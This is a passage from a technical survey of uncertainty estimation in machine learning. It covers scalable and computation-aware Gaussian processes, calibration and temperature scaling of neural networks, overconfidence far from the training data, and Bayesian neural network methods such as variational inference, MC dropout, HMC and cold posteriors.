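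Later work reduced the number of steps. The equations change little between successive settings of the kernel parameters during fitting, so Lin started each solution from the previous one. Together with a better estimate of the gradient, this made one solver 72 times faster on average. Dong, Lin and Hernández-Lobato (2025), in *Warm-Starting Iterative Gaussian Processes for Faster Sequential Inference*, extended the idea to growing datasets. When they added 100 observations to 1,000, reusing the old solution made the same solver up to 19 times faster, but it made conjugate gradients at most 1.8 times faster.

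On large datasets, users often stop the solver before it has converged. Lin allowed each solver ten passes through the matrix at each fitting step, on datasets of up to 1.8 million observations. On two of the datasets, conjugate gradients gave much worse predictions than two other solvers. A smaller remaining error in the equations did not reliably mean better predictions, so users can't judge the predictions from that error alone.

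### Counting unfinished computation as uncertainty

An approximate posterior normally ignores the error from limited computation. *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues, 2022) introduced a family of methods that add this error to the variance. The total variance has a mathematical part, from having finitely many observations, and a computational part, which shrinks with more computation.

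Their method conditions the GP on a few weighted sums of the observations instead of on every observation. If the columns of a matrix S hold the weights, the variance is

k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀS(Sᵀ(K + σ²I)S)⁻¹Sᵀk\*

The matrix to invert now has only as many rows as there are sums. Because the sums contain no more information than the observations, the variance is never below the exact variance. If the computer uses only the sum of the two observations in the two-point example, the variance at input 0.5 is 0.036, the same as the exact figure, because both observations have equal weight there. At input 2 the variance is 0.83, of which 0.55 is the exact variance and 0.28 is computational.

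The 2022 version took time quadratic in n. Wenger and colleagues made the time linear in their 2024 paper by restricting the weights so that most are zero, and they fitted a model to 1.8 million observations within a few hours on one GPU. The guarantee compares the method with an exact GP that has the same kernel and noise level. If the kernel's length scale is too long, the exact GP's variance is too small, and the added computational variance may not make up the difference.

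Avoiding overconfidence can also make the variance too large to be useful. *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports that when the weights come from conjugate gradients, the mean is typically much closer to the truth than the variance implies. In Lin's temperature test, the 2024 method with 256 weighted sums had an NLL of −0.22, slightly better than the Hensman method's −0.14 but much worse than the exact model's −1.14.

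### Exact inference on ten million observations

The largest exact GP among these examples, in *gp2Scale* (Noack, Risser and colleagues, 2026), relies on kernels that are exactly zero for most pairs of observations, so most entries in the covariance matrix are zero. The squared-exponential and Matérn kernels never reach zero, so they leave no entry empty. The simplest kernel in *gp2Scale*, a Wendland kernel, falls smoothly to zero at a chosen radius. More flexible versions let the length scale vary from place to place, or allow covariance between selected distant regions.

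In timing tests on synthetic data, fewer than one in a thousand entries of the covariance matrix were non-zero, and solving the equations with such a sparse matrix was fast. But finding the non-zero entries still required evaluating the kernel for every pair of observations, which took most of the time. Ten million observations make 10¹⁴ pairs. The inference is exact for the chosen kernel. With the Wendland kernel, the variance returns exactly to its prior value at any input further than the kernel's radius from all the data.

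Noack and colleagues ran the method on ten million temperature measurements from the United States, using 1,024 A100 GPUs. One step of fitting the kernel parameters took 477 seconds. After about 500 steps on a tenth of the data, they ran 100 steps on the full dataset, which took about 13 hours. They estimate that a complete run would need about 1,000 steps and take about a week.

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Hardware | Time |
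|---|---|---|---|
| Hensman method, 300 inducing points | 5.90 | One CPU node | About 4 hours |
| Inducing points with nearest neighbours | 5.21 | One CPU node | About 2 hours |
| Vecchia, 10 neighbours | 2.8602 | One CPU core | 5.2 hours |
| gp2Scale | 2.8509 | 1,024 GPUs | About 13 hours on the full data, unfinished |

The exact GP's error was 0.3% lower than that of the Vecchia approximation, which ran on a single processor core. The comparison used one run and measured only the accuracy of the mean, so it does not show that the exact variances were better at this scale. The evidence from smaller datasets is more favourable to the exact GP. On 20,000 measurements of land elevation, gp2Scale scored 64 and Vecchia scored 78 on the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for numerical predictions on which lower is better. Noack and colleagues recommend approximate methods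 when time or hardware is limited, and reserve gp2Scale for densely sampled functions whose behaviour changes from place to place.

### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

Another limit of GPs, which faster computation does not remove, is that the kernel determines in advance which inputs count as similar. The GP mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each observation. The data determine the weights but change the kernel only through a few parameters, such as a length scale for each input dimension. These parameters can turn off an irrelevant input, but they can't combine many inputs into a new feature, such as an edge or a word's meaning in context. A neural network adjusts its features and the weights on them together.

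Distance between pixel values can be a poor measure of how similar two images are. Suppose an image contains a vertical line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, with value 1 on a background of 0. If the line moves one column to the right, 40 pixels change, so the squared distance between the two images is 40. The squared distance from the original to a blank image is 20. Under a squared-exponential kernel with ℓ² = 20, the covariance with the original is 0.37 for the shifted line and 0.61 for the blank image.

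The variance has the same fault. After one observation of the original image, with a noise variance of 0.01, the GP's variance is 0.87 for the shifted line and 0.64 for the blank image, so it assigns lower uncertainty to the image that lacks the line. More data would help, but the GP would need examples of the line in many positions. A convolutional network can reuse what it learns in one position because it applies the same small filter across the whole image.

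For this reason, GPs with general-purpose kernels have usually been less accurate than neural networks on images and text. They can still do well on simple images. Noack and colleagues trained a GP on 60,000 handwritten digits to predict the probability that a digit is a 5. Its Brier score was 0.018, whereas always forecasting the share of 5s would score about 0.08.

The disadvantage also depends on how well the inputs already describe the properties that matter for the prediction. Lin compared a GP with graph neural networks, which learn features from a molecule's atoms and bonds, at predicting how strongly molecules bind to proteins. The GP was about as accurate as the best of these networks. When no suitable description is available, a network can learn the features and a kernel can then be applied to them, as in some of the single-pass methods in a later section.

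## Why ordinary training leaves a network with one answer

A neural network can learn features that a fixed kernel cannot, but ordinary training does not give its predictions the variance that a Gaussian process computes.

Training starts from random weights and ends with a single set of weights, a point estimate. With these weights fixed, the network always gives the same output for the same input, unless someone deliberately adds randomness. The loss depends on the network's outputs only at the training inputs. At other inputs, the output depends on which function training happened to reach among those that fit the data.

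Take the two points from the GP example, with targets 0 and 1 at inputs 0 and 1. Every function of the form

f(x) = x + c x(x − 1)

passes through both points, so every value of c gives zero loss. At input 5 the function equals 5 if c is 0, 25 if c is 1, and −15 if c is −1. Training returns one value of c and therefore one number at input 5. Nothing in that number shows how many other values of c fit the data equally well.

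Large networks have the same freedom on a much greater scale. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that minimising the training loss does not by itself limit a network's outputs away from the data. Some networks can reach the minimum loss with weights that give outputs of any size there. The starting weights and the optimiser determine which weights training reaches. They often lead to a fairly simple function, which helps accuracy, but training still produces only one function.

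### Least squares and Bayesian regression

Point estimates lack this information in much simpler models too. Least squares fits a straight line by finding the one intercept and slope that minimise the squared error. On the two points it gives the line y = x, which predicts 5 at input 5 but gives no variance for that prediction.

Bayesian linear regression uses the same straight-line model but computes a posterior over the intercept and slope. Suppose both have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance is 0.01. The posterior variance of the line's height at input x is then

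(101 − 200x + 201x²) / 10301

| New input | Least-squares prediction | Bayesian mean | Bayesian standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 4.91 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 9.81 | 1.33 |

The two methods use the same model and data and make nearly the same predictions, but only the Bayesian method returns a standard deviation. The difference therefore comes from the inference procedure, not the architecture. With 500 observations at each input and the same average targets, least squares would give the same line, but the Bayesian standard deviation at input 5 would fall from 0.63 to 0.03.

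A statistician can also compute a standard error for the least-squares line, which is 0.64 at input 5. This takes a separate calculation using the training inputs and the noise level, because the fitted intercept and slope are not enough to determine the standard error. The corresponding calculation for a network with millions of weights is much harder, and ordinary training omits it.

Many networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which amounts to finding the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior. The result is still a point estimate, and Hauberg points out in *Bayesian deep learning*, a 2026 lecture, that adding the prior this way does nothing to capture uncertainty. In the example, training with weight decay would return the line with intercept 0.01 and slope 0.98, again without a standard deviation.

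### What softmax probabilities mean

This argument also applies to classifiers. A classifier's softmax output is a probability distribution, but it is p(y | x, w), the prediction under one setting of the weights, and not the average over the posterior.

Suppose 7 of 10 patients with the same test results have a disease. A network flexible enough to fit this group minimises its loss by giving the disease a probability of 0.7. The best output would also be 0.7 if 700 of 1,000 such patients had the disease. But under a uniform prior on the disease rate, the posterior standard deviation of the rate is 0.13 with 10 patients and 0.014 with 1,000. The softmax output doesn't include this standard deviation.

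The 0.7 is still useful because it represents aleatoric uncertainty, and on familiar data it is often well calibrated. Most classifiers are trained to minimise the NLL, also called cross-entropy. This is a proper scoring rule, so the best output for a group of similar cases is the true frequency of the labels, which a single function can match. Where data are plentiful, the functions that fit them also mostly agree, so keeping only one loses little.

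*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* notes that a proper loss guarantees perfect calibration at its minimum, given infinite data. The model also has to be flexible enough to reach that minimum. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give an example where logistic regression, which passes a straight line through the logistic function, isn't flexible enough. Two classes are equally common, with inputs from class 0 spread evenly between −3 and 1 and inputs from class 1 spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where the ranges overlap, the true probability of class 1 is exactly 0.5, but the best logistic curve has to rise smoothly there and gives about 0.81 just below input 1.

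Błasiok and colleagues also prove that a model is close to calibrated when smooth corrections to its outputs can barely reduce its expected loss. A deep network can represent many such corrections with a few extra layers, so successful training should leave little for them to improve. However, this reasoning applies to the loss on new data, while training minimises the loss on the training set.

### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

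Many image classifiers of the 2010s had a large gap between training loss and test loss. In 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported that a 110-layer convolutional network had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A much older five-layer design had an ECE of 4.9%. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

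Once a network classifies every training image correctly, larger logits still reduce the training loss. With two classes and the other logit at 0, raising the logit for the correct class from 4 to 8 cuts the loss on an image from 0.018 to 0.0003. On a new image that belongs to the other class, the same change raises the loss from 4.0 to 8.0. In one of the 2017 training runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities became less reliable, as measured by the NLL on the same test images.

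Stopping earlier does not fully solve this. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) divide the loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after the best possible recalibration. The two errors reach their minimum at different points in training, so the network with the lowest validation loss is a compromise between them. Berta and colleagues recommend stopping when refinement error is lowest and correcting the calibration afterwards.

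The usual correction is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 without scaling, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 with T = 2. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. T is the value that minimises the NLL on labelled examples held out from training, with the weights fixed. In the 2017 experiments, temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

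The same loss can produce overconfidence in training and then correct it. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that fitting one number, the temperature T, is unlikely to overfit, whereas fitting a very large set of weights may. They add that overfitting is probably not the whole explanation, because in simpler models calibration does not steadily worsen as parameters are added. They also show that at the best temperature, the average NLL on the held-out examples equals the average entropy of the predictions. If the held-out set is so small that the network makes no mistakes on it, the fitted temperature goes to zero and every prediction becomes certain. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this.

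Temperature scaling adds no information about how many functions fit the data. With two classes, it does not change the ranking of inputs by confidence, so the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs from this confidence does not change either. A temperature fitted on familiar data may also be wrong for shifted data, which a later section examines.

### Calibration in newer image classifiers

The pattern from 2017 did not continue. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared 180 image classifiers in 2021 and found that several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than their predecessors. Vision transformers, which use an architecture first developed for language, were among the best.

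Błasiok and colleagues suggest that larger datasets explain the improvement, since minimising the training loss on massive data is almost the same as minimising the test loss. The 2021 results give this explanation limited support. Researchers pretrained versions of one convolutional network on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, then trained them on the same final task. After temperature scaling, their ECEs were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. More pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration, and the researchers consider architecture a likely cause of the differences between model families.

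More recent models err in the opposite direction. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer image classifiers were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older vision transformer. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the transformer, so most of ConvNeXt's miscalibration was a general lack of confidence that one number could correct.

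Results on ImageNet may not predict calibration on other tasks. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. Temperature scaling has also worked well on medical images. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites an earlier study by the same group on cervical cell samples, where temperature scaling reduced ECE by 85 to 95% for every architecture.

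Whether a point estimate is overconfident on familiar data therefore depends on the model, the training method and the task, and a small labelled sample is often enough to correct the overconfidence. A separate problem is that a point estimate keeps no record of the other functions that fit the training data, and this remains true even when the ECE is zero.

### Networks that output a variance

A regression network can have a second output for the variance of its prediction. If the outputs are a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), the Gaussian NLL for one example is, up to a constant,

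½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / 2σ²(x)

The first term penalises a variance that is larger than necessary, and the second penalises one that is too small for the error. Suppose the targets at some input are 8 in half of the cases and 12 in the other half. The loss is lowest with a mean of 10 and a variance of 4, whether the data contain two such cases or two thousand. This variance describes how much the targets scatter, just as a softmax output describes how often each label occurs. Hauberg likewise argues that a Gaussian model's variance captures the noise in the observations but not the accuracy of the prediction.

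The predicted variance can even be smallest where the data are scarcest. If a region contains only one training example, a flexible network can fit its mean exactly to that example. The error is then zero, and the loss falls without limit as the variance shrinks towards zero. Setting a minimum variance bounds the loss, but the network would still predict the least uncertainty where it has only one training example.

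Away from the data, the network extrapolates the variance as it does any other output. Many networks output the logarithm of the variance to keep it positive. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 at input 0 and 1 at input 1, and the network extends this trend linearly in the log variance. The standard deviation then halves with each further unit, reaching about 0.03 at input 6. If the noise had grown between 0 and 1 instead, the reported standard deviation would keep growing. Neither result depends on how many functions fit the data.

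### Confidence far from the training data

For classifiers, extrapolation can produce extreme confidence. Consider a classifier with two classes and a single weight w, whose logit for class 1 is wx. Suppose all training inputs lie between −2 and 2, and training ends with w = 2. The probability of class 1 is then

1 / (1 + e⁻²ˣ)

The predicted probability is 0.88 at x = 1 and differs from 1 by about 2 in a billion at x = 10. The confidence rises because the logit grows in proportion to x, although x = 10 is far outside the training data and the data provide no evidence about inputs near it. Averaging over a posterior for w would reduce this confidence, as the section on wide and linearised networks shows.

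*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the same thing happens in a large class of deep networks. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

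Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to a region after leaving it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the logits are

α V x + a

where the matrix V and the vector a are constant and each row of V belongs to one class. If no two rows of V are identical, then for almost every direction x one class has a larger entry in Vx than all the others. The gap between its logit and the rest grows in proportion to α, and its softmax probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it.

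Temperature scaling cannot remove this effect, because a fixed temperature only changes how far away the extreme confidence begins. With T = 10, the one-weight classifier's confidence falls to 0.88 at x = 10, but at x = 100 it is again within about 2 in a billion of 1.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues could still construct noise images that networks classified with high confidence. They reduced this confidence by adding noise images to each training batch, searching near each one for the version that the network classified most confidently, and penalising that confidence. The resulting networks were also less confident on unrelated sets of photographs, and their accuracy on the original task was similar.

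The theorem also does not cover networks with layer normalisation, a common operation that rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread. For infinitely wide regression networks trained with squared error, Ziomek and colleagues prove that a single such operation keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, within a fixed bound at every distance from the data. In their experiments with small networks, the outputs levelled off outside the training range with layer normalisation, whereas those of ordinary ReLU networks continued in a straight line. If a bound of this kind also held for a classifier's logits, its confidence could not get arbitrarily close to 1, but it could still be very high, since a logit of 20 is enough for the 2-in-a-billion figure.

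Some point-estimate classifiers become uncertain far from their training data. Hein and colleagues show this for radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of Gaussian bumps centred on the training inputs. Far from every centre, all the logits approach zero, so the classes receive equal probabilities. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to an ordinary network and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes. With ReLU layers, the extra class receives most of the probability far from the data. In both designs, the form of the output layer determines the low confidence in advance, and neither design compares the functions that fit the data.

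## Bayesian neural networks and the distribution over weights

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) averages its predictions over many settings of the weights, in proportion to their posterior probability. This average has an exact formula for the straight line in the previous section but not for a network with nonlinear layers, so every practical BNN approximates it.

Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

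p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The numerator is easy to compute for any one setting w. Computing the likelihood p(D | w) takes one pass through the training data, and the prior p(w) is usually an independent Gaussian on each weight. The denominator, the integral of p(D | w) p(w) over all the weights, has no closed form because the network's outputs depend nonlinearly on the weights. Integrating numerically on a grid with ten values per weight would take 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations for only 100 weights. Drawing weights at random from the prior doesn't help either, because almost none of the draws fit the data.

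Prediction requires a second integral over the same weight space, where the posterior has many separate peaks. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 50 units has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ equivalent orderings of its units. Other peaks correspond to different functions, and a good average of the network's predictions has to include them.

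Gillis and Trappenberg trace the Bayesian treatment of neural networks to David MacKay and Radford Neal. In 1992 MacKay approximated the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. This is the Laplace approximation, described in the next section. In his 1995 thesis, published as a book in 1996, Neal sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Most later methods also either fit a simple distribution to the posterior or sample from it.

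### Variational inference

Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions over the weights and looks for the member q(w) closest to the posterior. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log q(w) − log p(w | D) over weights drawn from q, and which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. This divergence contains the unknown p(D), but only as a constant. Minimising it is therefore the same as maximising

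E[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

where the expectation is over weights drawn from q. This quantity is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), because it never exceeds log p(D). The first term rewards weights that fit the data. The second keeps q close to the prior and stops it from shrinking to a point estimate. For one weight with prior mean 0 and variance 1, a q with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 has a penalty of 1.8, and a q equal to the prior has none.

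The usual variational family makes the mean-field assumption, which gives each weight its own Gaussian, independent of the others. This doubles the number of values to learn, because each weight needs a mean and a standard deviation. A Gaussian that included all the correlations between weights would need a number of values quadratic in the number of weights.

Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell and colleagues published in 2015, learns a mean m and a standard deviation s for each weight by gradient descent. At each step it draws standard Gaussian noise ε for every weight, sets w = m + sε, and computes the loss with these weights. Since w depends smoothly on m and s, backpropagation gives the gradient for both. At prediction time, the method draws several sets of weights and averages the network's outputs.

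The independence assumption changes the predictive uncertainty even for a straight line. In the two-point example of the previous section, the intercept and slope have a posterior correlation of −0.70, because a steeper line has to start lower to pass near both points. The best independent approximation ignores this correlation, so it understates the standard deviation at input 5 (0.50 instead of 0.63) and overstates it at input 0.5 (0.09 instead of 0.07).

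### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets each hidden unit's output to zero with some probability at every step and scales up the remaining outputs to compensate. Users normally switch it off after training, but in 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and passing the same input through the network many times, with different units set to zero each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the estimate of its uncertainty.

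Removing a unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, so each pass with dropout uses a random draw of the weights. Dropout therefore defines a distribution q(w) whose parameters are the trained weights. Under this Bayesian reading, training with dropout and weight decay approximately maximises the ELBO for this family of distributions. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the dropout objective is not strictly an ELBO.

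They also report an objection that Osband and colleagues raised in 2018: duplicating the data leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, and in a linear model the spread need not shrink as data accumulate. Suppose 100 hidden units each output 1, the network adds them up with a shared weight w, and each unit drops out with probability 0.5. If every training target is 1, the average squared error is

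(1 − 100w)² + 100w²

The best weight is 1/101, which gives a mean prediction of 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10. These figures are the same for ten training examples or ten million. The objection assumes a fixed dropout rate and fixed weight decay. Lowering the dropout rate to 0.01 would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.01, but the user or another fitting procedure would have to choose the rate to match the amount of data.

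### Gaps between clusters of data

Independent weights cause a more specific fault when the data form separate clusters. Consider a network with two ReLU units,

f(x) = w₁ ReLU(x) + w₂ ReLU(x − 1)

Every such function equals 0 at input 0, w₁ at input 1, and 2w₁ + w₂ at input 2. Suppose we observe the value 2 at input 2, with noise variance 0.01. Any pair of weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits this observation, so f(1) could take many values. But w₂ has to fall by 2 whenever w₁ rises by 1, and an approximation that treats the weights as independent cannot represent this dependence. It can keep f(2) near the observation only by giving w₁ a very small variance.

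| Input | Exact posterior standard deviation | Best independent Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (in the gap) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 2 (at the observation) | 0.10 | 0.14 |

These figures use priors with mean 0 and variance 1 on both weights. The approximation is nine times too confident in the gap and slightly underconfident at the observation.

Foong and colleagues prove general versions of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. With fixed first-layer weights and independent output weights, the variance at x is a constant plus a sum of squared ReLU outputs, each multiplied by the variance of one weight. Each term is convex in x, so their sum is too, and the variance between two points cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those points. Monte Carlo dropout also gives a convex variance if it does not drop inputs. The result is weaker when all the weights have independent Gaussian distributions.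 On segments of certain lines, such as those through the origin, the variance at a point nearer the origin than both ends of the segment cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the ends. A better optimiser or prior cannot remove these limits.

With two or more hidden layers, both families can in principle match any continuous mean and variance, but training did not find such solutions in the same paper's experiments. Between two clusters of data, both methods were often about ten times too confident compared with an exact reference, and adding layers did not help. Even when variational training started from a distribution with the right uncertainty between the clusters, training removed it, which suggests that the objective is part of the cause.

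This fault can make active learning worse than random sampling. In a test on data from ship engines, each model started with five labelled examples, and 50 more were added by repeatedly choosing the input with the highest variance. For a Gaussian process equivalent to an infinitely wide network, the test error was 0.04 with chosen examples and 0.12 with random ones. For a one-layer network with independent Gaussians, the error was 0.94 with chosen examples and 0.15 with random ones. The examples chosen for this network came from the outer clusters, and none came from those in between. Dropout also did worse with chosen examples, with an error of 0.69 compared with 0.22 for random ones.

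*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) shows why common tests miss this. On the same engine data, a one-layer ReLU network with independent Gaussians over its weights had an NLL of about −6 when the test examples were a random subset. The NLL averaged almost 2,000 when the test examples came from the middle third of one input's range and that third was left out of training.

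*Liberty or Depth* (2020) disputes how far the problem extends, arguing that deep networks need complex weight distributions less than shallow ones do. It shows that uncertainty in gaps in the data increases with depth. In a version of the experiment in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a one-layer network showed little uncertainty in the gap and a three-layer network showed much more, though still less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Depth can therefore reduce the problem, but training is not guaranteed to produce this benefit.

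### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a reference

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior itself. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface whose height is

U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w)

so well-fitting weights lie in the valleys. Each sample takes three steps. The algorithm first gives the particle a random momentum. It then simulates the particle's motion in many small steps, each of which needs the gradient of U over the whole dataset. Finally, it compares the total energy (height plus kinetic energy) before and after. Perfect simulation would conserve the energy, so any change comes from numerical error. If the energy has risen by an amount d, the algorithm accepts the new position with probability e⁻ᵈ, and otherwise keeps the old one. A rise of 0.5 gives a 61% chance of acceptance.

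*Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains that Markov chain Monte Carlo methods need the posterior only up to a constant factor. They compare the posterior density at two settings of the weights, and the unknown p(D) cancels because it scales both densities equally. Given enough time, the sampled weights follow the exact posterior.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on practical networks to obtain a reference for methods that need less computation. Their main experiment used a 20-layer convolutional network, ResNet-20, and 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They ran it on 512 of Google's TPU processors. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps over the full dataset. They ran three separate chains, discarding 50 samples from each and keeping 240. The total computation was equivalent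 to more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

They then measured how often other methods chose the same class as HMC on test images. They also measured total variation, which is half the sum of absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. The table's HMC row compares one chain with the other two. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is ordinary training on small random batches. Langevin sampling adds noise to SGD's steps and skips the acceptance test.

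| Method | Accuracy | Same class as HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Independent Gaussians | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than those of mean-field variational inference were, even though many researchers had regarded ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian inference. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that researchers should not judge BNNs by the performance of mean-field approximations. However, predictions closer to HMC's were not always better calibrated. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble and mean-field variational inference were the best calibrated, while HMC was somewhat underconfident. HMC was also less accurate than the ensemble on corrupted images, which a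 later section discusses.

HMC's lead over SGD also depends on the conditions of the experiment. The team left out data augmentation, the standard practice of training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each image, because it has no clear meaning as a likelihood. An earlier study trained a single, slightly different ResNet-20 with SGD, using augmentation and all 50,000 training images, and reached 92.2%, higher than any figure in the table.

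HMC is an imperfect reference. A standard diagnostic showed that the three chains agreed closely on 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10, but some individual weights had clearly not converged. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) later reported that the chains' accuracies differed by up to 8% on some corruptions. HMC still gives the best available picture of the posterior, but that picture is less reliable for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

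### Whether the prior can give useful uncertainty

The quality of even an exact posterior depends on its prior. Gelada and Buckman argued in a blog post that an uninformative prior cannot give useful uncertainty. Suppose there are ten possible inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, so there are 1,024 ways to label them. If the prior gives all of these equal probability, then two labellings remain after nine labels have been observed, and the tenth label still has a 50% chance of being 1.

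Gelada and Buckman apply the same reasoning to networks. Large networks can fit training data that include deliberately wrong labels, so some weight settings fit all the correct training labels but fail on new inputs. If the prior gives these settings about the same probability as settings that generalise, so does the posterior, however much data there is. They suspect that Gaussian priors on weights have this defect, because such priors assign similar density to nearby weights, and training moves the weights only slightly whether the labels are right or wrong. They suggest that if BNNs work in practice, it may be because their approximations are far from the true posterior. They call this last part of the argument speculation.

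Andrew Gordon Wilson, who had defended BNNs in the same debate, argues in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* that averaging over solutions, not using a prior, distinguishes Bayesian methods from those that optimise for a single solution. In a 2020 paper, he and Izmailov added that a vague prior over weights can still be informative about functions, because the architecture makes some functions more probable than others. A convolutional network, for example, gives more probability to functions that treat an object similarly wherever it appears. The prior density at two weight settings is also a poor guide to the probability of the two functions, which depends on how many other settings produce each one.

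The HMC results count against the strong form of Gelada and Buckman's suspicion. If the prior had not favoured functions that generalise, a close approximation to the posterior would have had near 10% accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images, but it reached almost 90%. The result also held across a wide range of prior variances. But these results only measure accuracy. Gelada and Buckman's demand for evidence that the prior gives good uncertainty still applies to inputs far from the data, where the observations constrain the functions least.

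Some common priors are clearly poor. Foong and colleagues calculate that, in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, Gaussian priors with variance 1 on every weight give the outputs a standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin. Dividing each variance by the number of incoming connections avoids this. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew random ResNet-20 networks from the variance-1 prior. A typical network assigned nearly all the CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes.

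### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues also found that BNNs predict better with a posterior deliberately made sharper than the Bayesian one. They raised the Bayesian posterior to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the posterior unchanged, and a lower one gives a "cold" posterior. With T = 1/10, every observation counts ten times. In the coin example of the first section, three heads would have the same effect as thirty, and the coin that favours heads would have nearly all the posterior probability.

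For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, sharpening the posterior with temperatures below 1/10 clearly improved accuracy and NLL, while the posterior at temperature 1 did worse than a single SGD network. A film review classifier showed the same pattern. Several earlier papers had also used sharpened posteriors, sometimes by accident. Sharpening should not help if Bayesian averaging is the right procedure and the model is adequate.

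The same paper first tested whether sampling errors caused the effect. Changing the batch size didn't remove it, and an asymptotic analysis ruled out a shortage of samples. In small networks with data generated from the prior itself, temperature 1 was best and the sampler agreed closely with HMC. The remaining possible causes were the prior and the likelihood. The effect persisted at every prior variance tested and grew with the size of the network.

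Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation. When they reran the 2020 code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. Augmentation effectively gives the network more data than the likelihood accounts for, so sharpening the posterior is a reasonable correction. Augmentation does not explain the effect on the film reviews, where the original experiments had a clean likelihood. In the 2021 experiments, HMC gave its best accuracy and NLL on that task at temperature 1. The two teams used different samplers and different prior variances (1 in 2020 and 1/40 in 2021), and either difference could account for the disagreement.

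Aitchison (2020) proposed a third explanation, that the effect comes from how datasets are curated. If curators keep an image only when several labellers agree on it, each label is stronger evidence than a single opinion. With three labellers, the chance that all of them choose a class of probability p is p³, so the likelihood should count the label three times. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that curation accounts for only part of the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of those three factors alone.

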